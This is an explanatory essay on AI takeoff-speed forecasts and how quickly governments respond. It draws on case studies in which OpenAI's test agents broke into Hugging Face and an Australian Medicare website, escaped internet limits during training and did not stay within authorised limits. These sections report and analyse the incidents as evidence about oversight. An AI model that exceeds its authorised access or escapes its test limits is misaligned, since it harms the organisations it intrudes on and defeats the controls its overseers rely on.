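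The labour market adjusted to ICT in much the same way, by replacing one generation with another. Whether the affected towns adapted depends on the measure. Judged by the number of jobs in 2019, they recovered within about a decade, but many of the people who lost their jobs in 2003 never did. Slower import growth would have given more of these people time to retire or find other work, which is also the aim of Lehr and Restrepo's tax on automation.

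Governments influenced how fast the imports arrived. In 2000, Congress voted to make low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent, which removed the yearly risk that they would rise. Pierce and Schott (2016) found in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* that jobs disappeared faster in the industries where that risk had been greatest.

The quotas on clothing and textiles show how a slow change can become a fast one. In 1994, rich countries agreed to remove them over ten years so that producers could prepare. But the agreement let them leave about half of the trade until the final day, and the United States left most of its sensitive products until last. When the remaining quotas ended on 1 January 2005, Chinese shipments surged. Later that year, American officials negotiated new limits with China.

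## How forecasters model fast and gradual AI transitions

Clothing producers knew ten years in advance when the textile quotas would end, but nobody has such a date for advanced AI, so forecasters model how quickly it might arrive. Many of these forecasters study *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability, and call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. But they define its start and end differently, and some transitions they call slow would give a legislature time to pass only one or two major laws.

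### Hours, years or decades

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic definitions of AI takeoff in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his account, takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult in general intellectual ability, and ends when it is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

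In a slow takeoff, governments could try one policy after another, train experts and negotiate treaties, and people who were losing out could organise. A moderate takeoff would leave too little time to build new political systems or surveillance regimes, but governments could apply the ones they already had. In a fast takeoff, people would have almost no chance to deliberate, and the outcome "essentially depends on preparations previously put in place".

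Even in the fastest case, that last point counts against the claim that speed alone predicts whether institutions can adapt. If a takeoff lasted one day, a government that had already arranged to shut down large data centres at short notice might stop it, but a government without such a plan could not.

Bostrom also thinks upheaval could help or hinder a response. If AI flooded the labour market over a few years, laid-off workers might push a government into measures it would have refused in calmer times. But the same disorder could let small groups gain unusual power.

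He expected a fast or moderate takeoff, reasoning from a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply once AI reached human level, first because investors would take more interest and then because the AI would work on improving itself. He thought recalcitrance would probably be low at that stage. Bostrom's formula has no separate term for institutions, although strict regulation could raise recalcitrance.

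*Superintelligence 6*, a post for a reading group on the book, raises two objections. The first is that developers would probably have used up the easy gains, such as buying more hardware or having the machine read the internet, before it reached human level. The second is that more effort does not mean one project could contribute more to its own progress than the rest of the world does. Developers did train language models on much of the internet long before those models could do most human work, which supports the first objection.

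### A slow takeoff that would not feel slow

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff by economic growth. According to AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, he defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

The world economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19% a year. At that pace, output would have grown by about 77%, instead of about 10%, between the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act and the day the Act came into force. If output doubled in four years and then doubled again in the fifth, that would still count as a slow takeoff.

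Christiano considered a slow takeoff more likely because cruder versions of a technology are easier to build, and he thought cruder AI would already be very useful. In his view, governments would face upheaval before the most powerful systems existed. They would have more warning than in Bostrom's fast takeoff, but they might still be dealing with several crises when those systems arrived.

The definition doesn't include institutions, but economic growth partly depends on them. If regulators kept AI out of hospitals and banks for ten years, output would rise more slowly, and the takeoff might count as slow for that reason. People could also lose control of AI while the economy was still growing at 5% a year, so output can be a poor measure of the danger.

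A slow takeoff is not always safer. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, suggests that people would probably halt a project if they saw good reason to expect sudden danger from it. If AI abilities grew gradually, researchers might take each small step without reassessing the risk. The post also gives the main counterargument, that people could experiment with weaker systems first. Such experiments help only if the weaker systems fail in the same ways as the stronger ones.

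### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson thinks "slow takeoff" is a misleading name for gradual progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but very steeply.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. This clock starts well before Bostrom's. Davidson measures progress by *effective compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms:

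effective compute = software quality × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

His estimate takes four steps.

1. AI that can do every task needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do a fifth of them. This is a guess, and Davidson considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He drew partly on language models. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more leaps of that size might be enough.
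2. If only people did the research, effective compute would roughly triple each year. It would then take about eight years to grow 10,000-fold.
3. A more detailed simulation adds bottlenecks, which lengthen the period to about twelve years. It then lets AI take over part of the research and the wider economy, which shortens it to about five.
4. Davidson then ran the simulation with many different combinations of inputs. The median was about three years.

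The table shows how wide the range is. The last column gives Davidson's personal estimates, which allow for sudden breakthroughs and for delays that the simulation leaves out.

| Chance that takeoff is shorter | Simulation | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

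Davidson guesses that AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks would follow in less than another year.

His definition leaves out much of the friction that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from changing their work to use it, and could make the change within a year if they made it a priority. AI meets this definition whether or not they do make it a priority. The simulation also leaves out the time between developing AI and deploying it.

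Investors, however, do respond once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. They "wake up" to its value and spend much more on chips and research. The largest training run's share of the world's computing power then triples each year until it reaches a limit. This reaction shortens takeoff. The simulation includes no reaction that would lengthen it, such as governments passing laws at a similar point.

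### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach particular milestones. The first is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

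The group had relied on METR's time horizons, but it is unclear how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which its forecasters prefer, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. If *u* is the uplift today, *U* the uplift that an Automated Coder would bring, and *d* the time in which *u* − 1 doubles, then in the simplest version:

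months remaining = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. With these values, the formula puts the Automated Coder 21 months away, in about May 2028. A doubling time of ten months would move the date to early 2030. If the doubling time stayed at five months but uplift today were only 1.2, the date would be about May 2029. An uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range METR found in a study that METR thinks understated the effect.

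All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. But they chose many of the inputs themselves, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

For the question of institutions, the most important change in August was that the forecasters began predicting only what would happen if nothing but technical difficulty held AI back. They had not previously been clear about whether they were predicting this or what would actually happen. The new forecasts leave out any government action to slow AI, so using their dates to argue that governments will fail to slow it is circular.

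The forecasters treat a slowdown as possible. Eleven days earlier, the AI Futures Project had published tentative proposals for American rules to pace AI development, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. Their model can now estimate the effects of a policy that reduces the computing power available for AI development, but a user has to enter the policy because the model does not predict when a frightened government would adopt one.

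The group's scenario AI 2027 gives some reason to trust forecasts of political reactions less than forecasts of AI progress, although one scenario is a small test. When the group compared the scenario with events, it estimated that progress had been about 70% to 90% as fast as predicted. Its largest quantitative error was in how much the public cared about AI, though it suspects that it chose a poor survey to measure this. In the scenario, China also merged its AI projects and made computing power a national priority by mid-2026, but the group has seen no sign that China did so.

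### Models with friction

Economists usually build some resistance to change into their models. GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, combines a model of AI development with a model of the economy. In the model, as developers use more computing power, AI can take over more tasks, the economy grows, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. GATE also includes *adjustment costs*, which make expanding quickly more expensive than expanding slowly.

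Economists often assume that adjustment costs rise with the square of the amount built in a year. On that assumption, a country that built ten years' worth of data centres in one year would pay ten times as much in adjustment costs as a country that spread the same work over ten years. These costs slow an AI boom, but they reflect only the difficulty of expanding quickly. They do not rise when voters become alarmed or fall when a regulator hires more staff.

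Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, modelled workers in more detail. In their model AI can *automate* a task, *augment* workers so that they do it faster, or *simplify* it so that it requires less skill. People learn on the job and can change occupation. Each year, someone in occupation *k* compares every occupation *j* by adding up:

log *w*_j + log *ε*_j + *μ*_j − *κ*(*k*, *j*) + *βV*_j

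Here *w*_j is the wage the worker would earn with their skills, *ε*_j is luck, *μ*_j is how pleasant the job is, and *βV*_j is the discounted value of the worker's later career after a year in that job. The cost of switching, *κ*, is the friction. If *κ* were 0.2, a worker who cared only about this year would need a wage at least 22% higher to move to an equally pleasant job.

Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model from American survey records that follow people through their careers. They used several language models to rate what AI could do to each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress. Average wages rose and inequality fell across these scenarios. In the moderate scenario, average wages rose by 28%, and the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage fell by 24%. Simplification caused most of the fall in inequality, because it let less-skilled workers compete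 for jobs that had been closed to them.

These results assume that everyone adopts AI. Less-skilled workers have so far been slower to adopt it, so Althoff and Reichardt estimated the cost of adoption from current use. Including that cost reduced the fall in the wage ratio to 15% and the rise in average wages from 28% to 0.3%. AI was equally capable in both versions, so the difference came entirely from how hard it was for people to adopt it.

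The comparison between slow and rapid progress is less useful for judging the effect of speed, because AI can do more in each task in the rapid scenario, so the change is larger as well as faster. The model also assumes perfectly competitive labour markets, which may make the transition look easier than it would be.

Switching and adoption costs are also held fixed in the model. Althoff and Reichardt call lowering adoption costs a key aim for policy, but their model does not include a school system that responds by teaching people to use AI.

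### What experts expect

Models leave out much that an experienced official might consider, so surveys of experts are a useful check. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked specialists whether governments would keep up. They ran a *Policy Delphi*, a survey in several rounds that aims to bring out disagreements about policy as well as consensus. Of the 203 experts on European AI policy they invited, 22 responded in the first round: eight academics, seven people at NGOs and think tanks, five policymakers and two people in industry.

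Ojanen and colleagues asked respondents to rate one statement that AI would develop "too fast for governments to keep up, resulting in regulatory gaps" over the next ten years. They report that 81% considered this likely or very likely, which corresponds to 18 of 22 people. The other four gave a middle rating. Most respondents also considered it undesirable.

This is good evidence that a small group of specialists was worried, but poor evidence that speed causes the gaps. The statement already named speed as the reason, so respondents could not say that gaps were likely for another reason, such as weak enforcement or lobbying. Nobody asked them what would happen if AI developed half as fast. Only about one in nine invited experts took part in that round, and people who study AI regulation may be more worried about it than others. They answered in April and May 2024, before the AI Act came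 into force.

The respondents' comments varied more than their scores. One wrote that democracies are slow because they have to consult every group in society, and suggested more agile ways to make decisions. Another wrote that the old argument that regulation necessarily lags behind innovation is not universally true. That respondent thought regulation should set out the values that new technologies have to meet, rather than respond to each one in turn.

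In the second round, panelists rated what would keep European AI rules effective as technology changed. Of the 18 who answered, 12 rated enough money and staff for enforcement as very important, more than for any other option. Technology-neutral definitions and *regulatory sandboxes*, in which firms test products under supervision, scored lower. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that durable regulation depends mainly on whether institutions can enforce and update their rules. Most of the panel expected AI to outpace governments, but the answers suggest that a government's capacity affects how far it falls behind.

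### From a fast forecast to a failed institution

Predicting that institutions will fail requires an estimate of how quickly they respond as well as a forecast of rapid AI progress. Suppose a legislature starts work on a law when AI can automate a fifth of cognitive tasks, and takes about three years and three months to finish it, as the European Union did with the AI Act. In slightly more than half of Davidson's simulations, AI can automate all of them before the law is ready. At his 90th percentile for the length of this transition, the legislature would have time to pass three such laws in succession. Even someone who accepted his model and knew exactly how long the law would take could not be confident that it would be ready in time.

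When institutions start responding matters as much as how long the transition lasts. A legislature that started when Davidson's investors do, at 6% of tasks, would also have the time AI takes to get from 6% to 20%. The law's purpose would matter too. A rule for shutting down a dangerous training run has to be ready before that run, but support for displaced workers could start later and still help many of them.

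Speed is a much better guide to whether institutions will fail in a takeoff of hours or days than in one of several years, because no legislature could pass a law in hours or days. Even then, the forecast of failure applies only to institutions that had not prepared. Davidson and the AI Futures Project expect something closer to several years. Over that period, a forecast of whether institutions adapt depends much more on assumptions about how people react, which their models leave out.

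Forecasters could add a government that responds to automation. In the simplest version, legislators would behave like the investors in Davidson's model. They would start responding at a set level of automation, then limit AI development or hire inspectors at a set rate. The model could then produce a takeoff that slows down because the government responded to it. Its results would depend heavily on the level and the rate, and there are few past cases from which to estimate either. A forecaster could still try a wide range of values and report how often institutions kept up.

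## Whether institutions can change their own speed

A forecaster who wanted to include a government in a takeoff model would need to know how quickly real governments respond and whether they can learn to respond faster. Three recent cases are dated precisely enough to help answer these questions: the European Union's AI Act, an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, and a break-in at an Australian government website.

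These delays have different causes. Sometimes the limit is *detection*, because nobody knows there is a problem. Sometimes it is *procedure*, because people know but must first complete fixed steps, such as a consultation or a vote. And sometimes people who could act sooner decide not to, which is a *political choice*, or a commercial one if they run a company. A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. Simpler legislative procedure, for example, won't help an agency that doesn't know someone has broken into its website.

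### Three years for a law, eight months to delay it

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the Act was adopted in June 2024, and it came into force that August. The proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations, so they used part of those three years to adapt the law to a changing technology.

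Companies that make general-purpose models had to follow the new rules from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal. Legislators chose the last two years of that delay when they wrote a phased timetable into the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

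The Act's stricter duties for *high-risk* systems, which cover uses such as hiring, education, credit checks and policing, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to postpone them, and the postponement came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, according to Liu.

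The same institutions took 39 months to make the law and about eight to delay part of it. Changing some dates is easier than writing a hundred articles, so the comparison is not entirely fair. But legislators had a deadline, and many companies and governments wanted the change. They could move quickly when powerful groups wanted them to, as the British Parliament did when it faced machine-breakers in 1812.

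The delay was partly procedural. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, and the standards were late. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission first proposed tying the length of the delay to when the standards were ready. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which gave companies certainty but meant that the duties would not start early even if the standards were ready early. The delay was also partly a political choice, because legislators wanted to reduce the burden on business.

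### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) dates the breach to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and made its role public the next day.

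OpenAI took further steps within weeks. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 26 August it published a technical report alongside independent reports by METR and Redwood Research. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, also halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

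European regulators were slower to ask about the attack, even though their new powers began 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. They started using those powers quickly, sending makers of general-purpose models the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the Commission did not send OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about their incidents until 6 November, 108 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

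Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave that date in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture. One reason she gave was that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

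Staffing probably contributed to the delay. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the Commission's AI Office had 145 employees, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission wanted 38 more for enforcement, but hiring them had to wait for the 2027 budget. The Commission also faced pressure from Donald Trump, who had threatened Europe with severe consequences for fining American technology companies.

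The law was unclear too. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, not models in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during a test but do apply once a model escapes from it and affects the European market. Bennett Moses calls this kind of problem uncertainty, and the Commission would have faced it even if AI had taken another ten years to reach this point.

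By early December the Commission had still only asked questions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed an industry-wide investigation on 30 September, but Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. If so, the attack did not prompt it.

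### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It saw some non-public files but, as far as OpenAI and the government could tell, no patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a day-by-day account of what followed, based on documents released to parliament.

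OpenAI discovered the incident only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to review its agents' past behaviour. It had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the agency in charge of the website. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it on 24 September.

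The website stayed open for 88 days after the break-in, and the agency knew about the problem for fewer than six. Even if its staff had acted on OpenAI's email at once, the weakness would have remained for 83 days. The agency also failed to notice the intrusion. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, agrees that it might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

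Kwon appeared before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and apologised. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had learned it was better to give partial information early. He also said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report such breaches (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

Earlier detection might have helped others besides Australia. The June break-in came 22 days before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed the break-in within a week or two, it would have known that its agents could do this and had a chance to tighten its tests before July.

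### Where the time went

The table lists the delays in the three cases and adds an AI audit law that Illinois's governor signed in July 2026. The last column is a judgement, because several causes often overlapped.

| Step | Time taken | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: proposal to entry into force | 39 months | Procedure and political disagreement |
| AI Act: entry into force to powers over general-purpose models | 24 months | Political choice |
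| AI Act: entry into force to duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 40 months | Late standards and political choice |
| Postponement of high-risk duties: proposal to entry into force | 8 months | Procedure |
| Hugging Face: start of breach to OpenAI's discovery | 8 days | Detection |
| Hugging Face: discovery to OpenAI's public disclosure | 2 days | Company's choice |
| Hugging Face: disclosure to EU questions about the incidents | 108 days | Procedure, staffing and unclear law |
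| Medicare: breach to OpenAI's internal record | up to 54 days | Detection |
| Medicare: internal record to notice | at least 29 days | Company's choice |
| Medicare: notice to closing the website | 5 days | Procedure |
| Medicare: notice to a new binding rule | not before 2027 | Procedure and political choice |
| Illinois: signature to first audits | at least 17 months | Political choice |

These figures suggest that an institution's response speed can vary. The EU's legislators worked almost five times as fast on the postponement as on the original Act. The Commission sent its first formal requests 22 days after it gained its powers but took 96 days to ask about the incidents. A model with a single response speed for the EU would get at least one of these response times badly wrong.

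But there may be a limit to how quickly institutions can make new rules. None of these institutions made a new binding rule in less than eight months, and the rule that took eight months only amended an existing one. At a doubling time of 129 days, METR's time horizon for AI agents would almost quadruple in eight months. An institution that wants to respond within weeks therefore has to use powers it already has.

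### When a quick response is not enough

OpenAI paused training quickly, but the pause did not solve the problem. On 20 September, 23 days after the company restarted its largest training run, another of its agents got past the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. OpenAI could stop its own training far faster than a legislature could have forced it to, but it also decided for itself when to restart.

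Closing the Medicare website was a quick and adequate response for that site, but it did little for anyone else. OpenAI eventually notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Preventing the next breach would take better tests inside AI companies, stronger security on public websites and a way for AI companies and website operators to warn each other.

In November the Australian government promised to do more. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports plans for a new regulator, compulsory reporting of breaches and independent checks of advanced models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that companies could face large penalties, and that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered in September. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require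 AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the review recommended only that the government "consider" making reporting mandatory, and that the bill would not reach parliament until 2027.

These promises did not yet meet Liu's standard for a substantive response. A compulsory reporting rule could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI finding the breach and Australia learning of it, but none of the 54 days before OpenAI found it.

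### Rules prepared in advance

Legislators can help institutions respond faster by doing slow work, such as changing the law, in advance. The best evidence comes from Covid-19 testing. South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first cases on about 20 January 2020. After MERS, a related disease, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country had changed its law so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. They met test makers a week after the first Covid-19 case and approved the first commercial test on 4 February. American health officials relied on their own test, which turned out to be faulty, and until 29 February they did not let other laboratories use theirs without prior approval. By mid-March, South Korea had tested more than 250,000 people, far more than the United States, which has over six times the population.

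Both countries faced the same virus from the same week, so the speed of its arrival cannot explain the difference. South Korea's preparation worked well partly because Covid resembled the disease it had prepared for. Its capable laboratories and health officials also helped.

Preparation also helped Europe. Without the AI Act in place in July 2026, the Commission would have had to start with a proposal, and its questions to OpenAI might have had no legal force for years. A voluntary code under the Act, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. OpenAI took far longer to tell Australia, where the code does not apply.

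Legislators who write rules in advance may prepare for the wrong thing. Those who drafted the AI Act thought mainly about models that companies sell, but the first serious incident involved models that a company was still testing. Rules that describe a harm rather than a technology are less likely to have this problem. Denmark, for example, pays many people who lose their jobs up to 90% of their former wages for two years while they retrain, whether they lost the job to a robot, a recession or a foreign competitor. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*, which presents the views of the economist Philippe Aghion, cites research by Alexandra Roulet finding that this support removes the damage to health that usually follows when a business closes.

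Aghion worries more that governments, regulators and schools will adapt too slowly than that AI will run out of new ideas. Denmark partly solves this problem for workers because its law already defines who gets help, so legislators don't have to pass a new one after each shock. Liu wants to extend this approach with automatic funds and with *triggers*, which start a response when a measure that legislators chose beforehand passes a certain level. Triggers need good data, though, and one based on lost jobs would miss the shorter hours in Liu's warehouse example.

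Preparation can also favour the companies it is meant to control. Few voters follow the drafting of a rule about a harm that has not happened yet, while the companies it would affect can afford to send experts to every meeting. A legislature can reduce this risk by publishing drafts and paying for independent advice, but both take some of the time that preparation is supposed to save.

### Powers to act without a new law

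A legislature can also give an agency broad powers and let it decide how to use them. Italy's data protection authority was able to act against ChatGPT under existing privacy law, without an AI law. On 30 March 2023, four months after the chatbot's launch, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked access in Italy, then added information about how it used personal data, a way for people to object to that use and an age check. It restored the service on 28 April.

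That was much faster than any legislation, and it changed the product. But the order stopped all use, including harmless use. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, estimated that the output of Italian software developers on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found that more Italians used tools to get around the block. An agency that can act within days needs to be able to narrow or withdraw an order just as quickly.

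Emergency powers can be harder to withdraw. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set several of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but it then repeatedly renewed most of them. Officials secretly used one of these powers to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, which the public learned only in 2013. In 2015, more than thirteen years after the Act passed, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised collection on that scale.

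Expiry dates are still worth having, because they force legislators to vote again. They would work better if the agency had to publish, before each vote, how it had used the power. Secrecy makes that difficult, even in a small case. The Australian government, for example, did not publish the findings of its review of the Medicare breach, so outsiders could not judge whether the 18 recommendations followed from them. Albanese suggested that the reason was national security.

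Understaffed agencies may also delegate work to the companies they regulate. America's aviation regulator let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, which saved time and used expertise that the regulator lacked. After two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators found serious failures in how Boeing and the regulator had handled a new flight-control system. AI regulators could easily come to rely on companies in the same way, since most people who can examine an advanced model work for a company that makes one.

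The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, similarly asked where the planned regulator would find its experts. Touzet, of the campaign group SaferAI, told Soares that Europe's small enforcement staff should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That would let the AI Office respond faster where the danger is probably greatest, but it would leave less attention for other companies. More staff would help with both, and the Pour Demain report that Lawfare cites recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Illinois may benefit from waiting until 2028 if it uses the time to find and train auditors, but otherwise it will face the same shortage later.

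### AI inside government

Governments could use AI to speed up their own work, and detecting problems is probably the most promising place to start. OpenAI uses AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data in its review of its agents' behaviour, far more than people could read, and spends over $500,000 a day on the work. Governments could similarly search their own systems. In October 2026, security researchers used AI to find weaknesses in a popular programming language, and Australia had to take several government websites offline for repairs. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said afterwards that the government should use such tools to find weaknesses before others do.

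AI can also shorten procedure. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool sorted the responses into themes, and officials who checked the results found them very close to the themes they had identified themselves. American agencies might save months on the public comments they have to answer. But AI also makes comments easier to write. Even before modern chatbots, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to an American regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake, according to investigators in New York. If the number of comments grows faster than an agency's ability to sort real from fake, its procedure will get slower.

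A regulator also risks capture if it relies on a company's model to examine that company's reports, because it has to trust the product it is supposed to check. It could use a rival's model or run its own, though its own might be less capable. OpenAI's search of its own records has the same weakness, because outsiders mostly learn what OpenAI's models found and OpenAI decided to report.

Automation can speed up a government's work while making it less accurate, as it did at Services Australia's predecessor. From 2016 the agency looked for welfare overpayments with an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, that did not use AI. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported every two weeks. This produced false debts for many people whose earnings varied, such as a student who worked only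 in the summer. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 cases a year, and the new system could start that many in a week.

The agency expected people to prove they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years before. The government accepted in November 2019 that debts based on this method were unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The old system had been slow mainly because an official checked each case with the employer or the person concerned, and those checks would have caught many of the errors.
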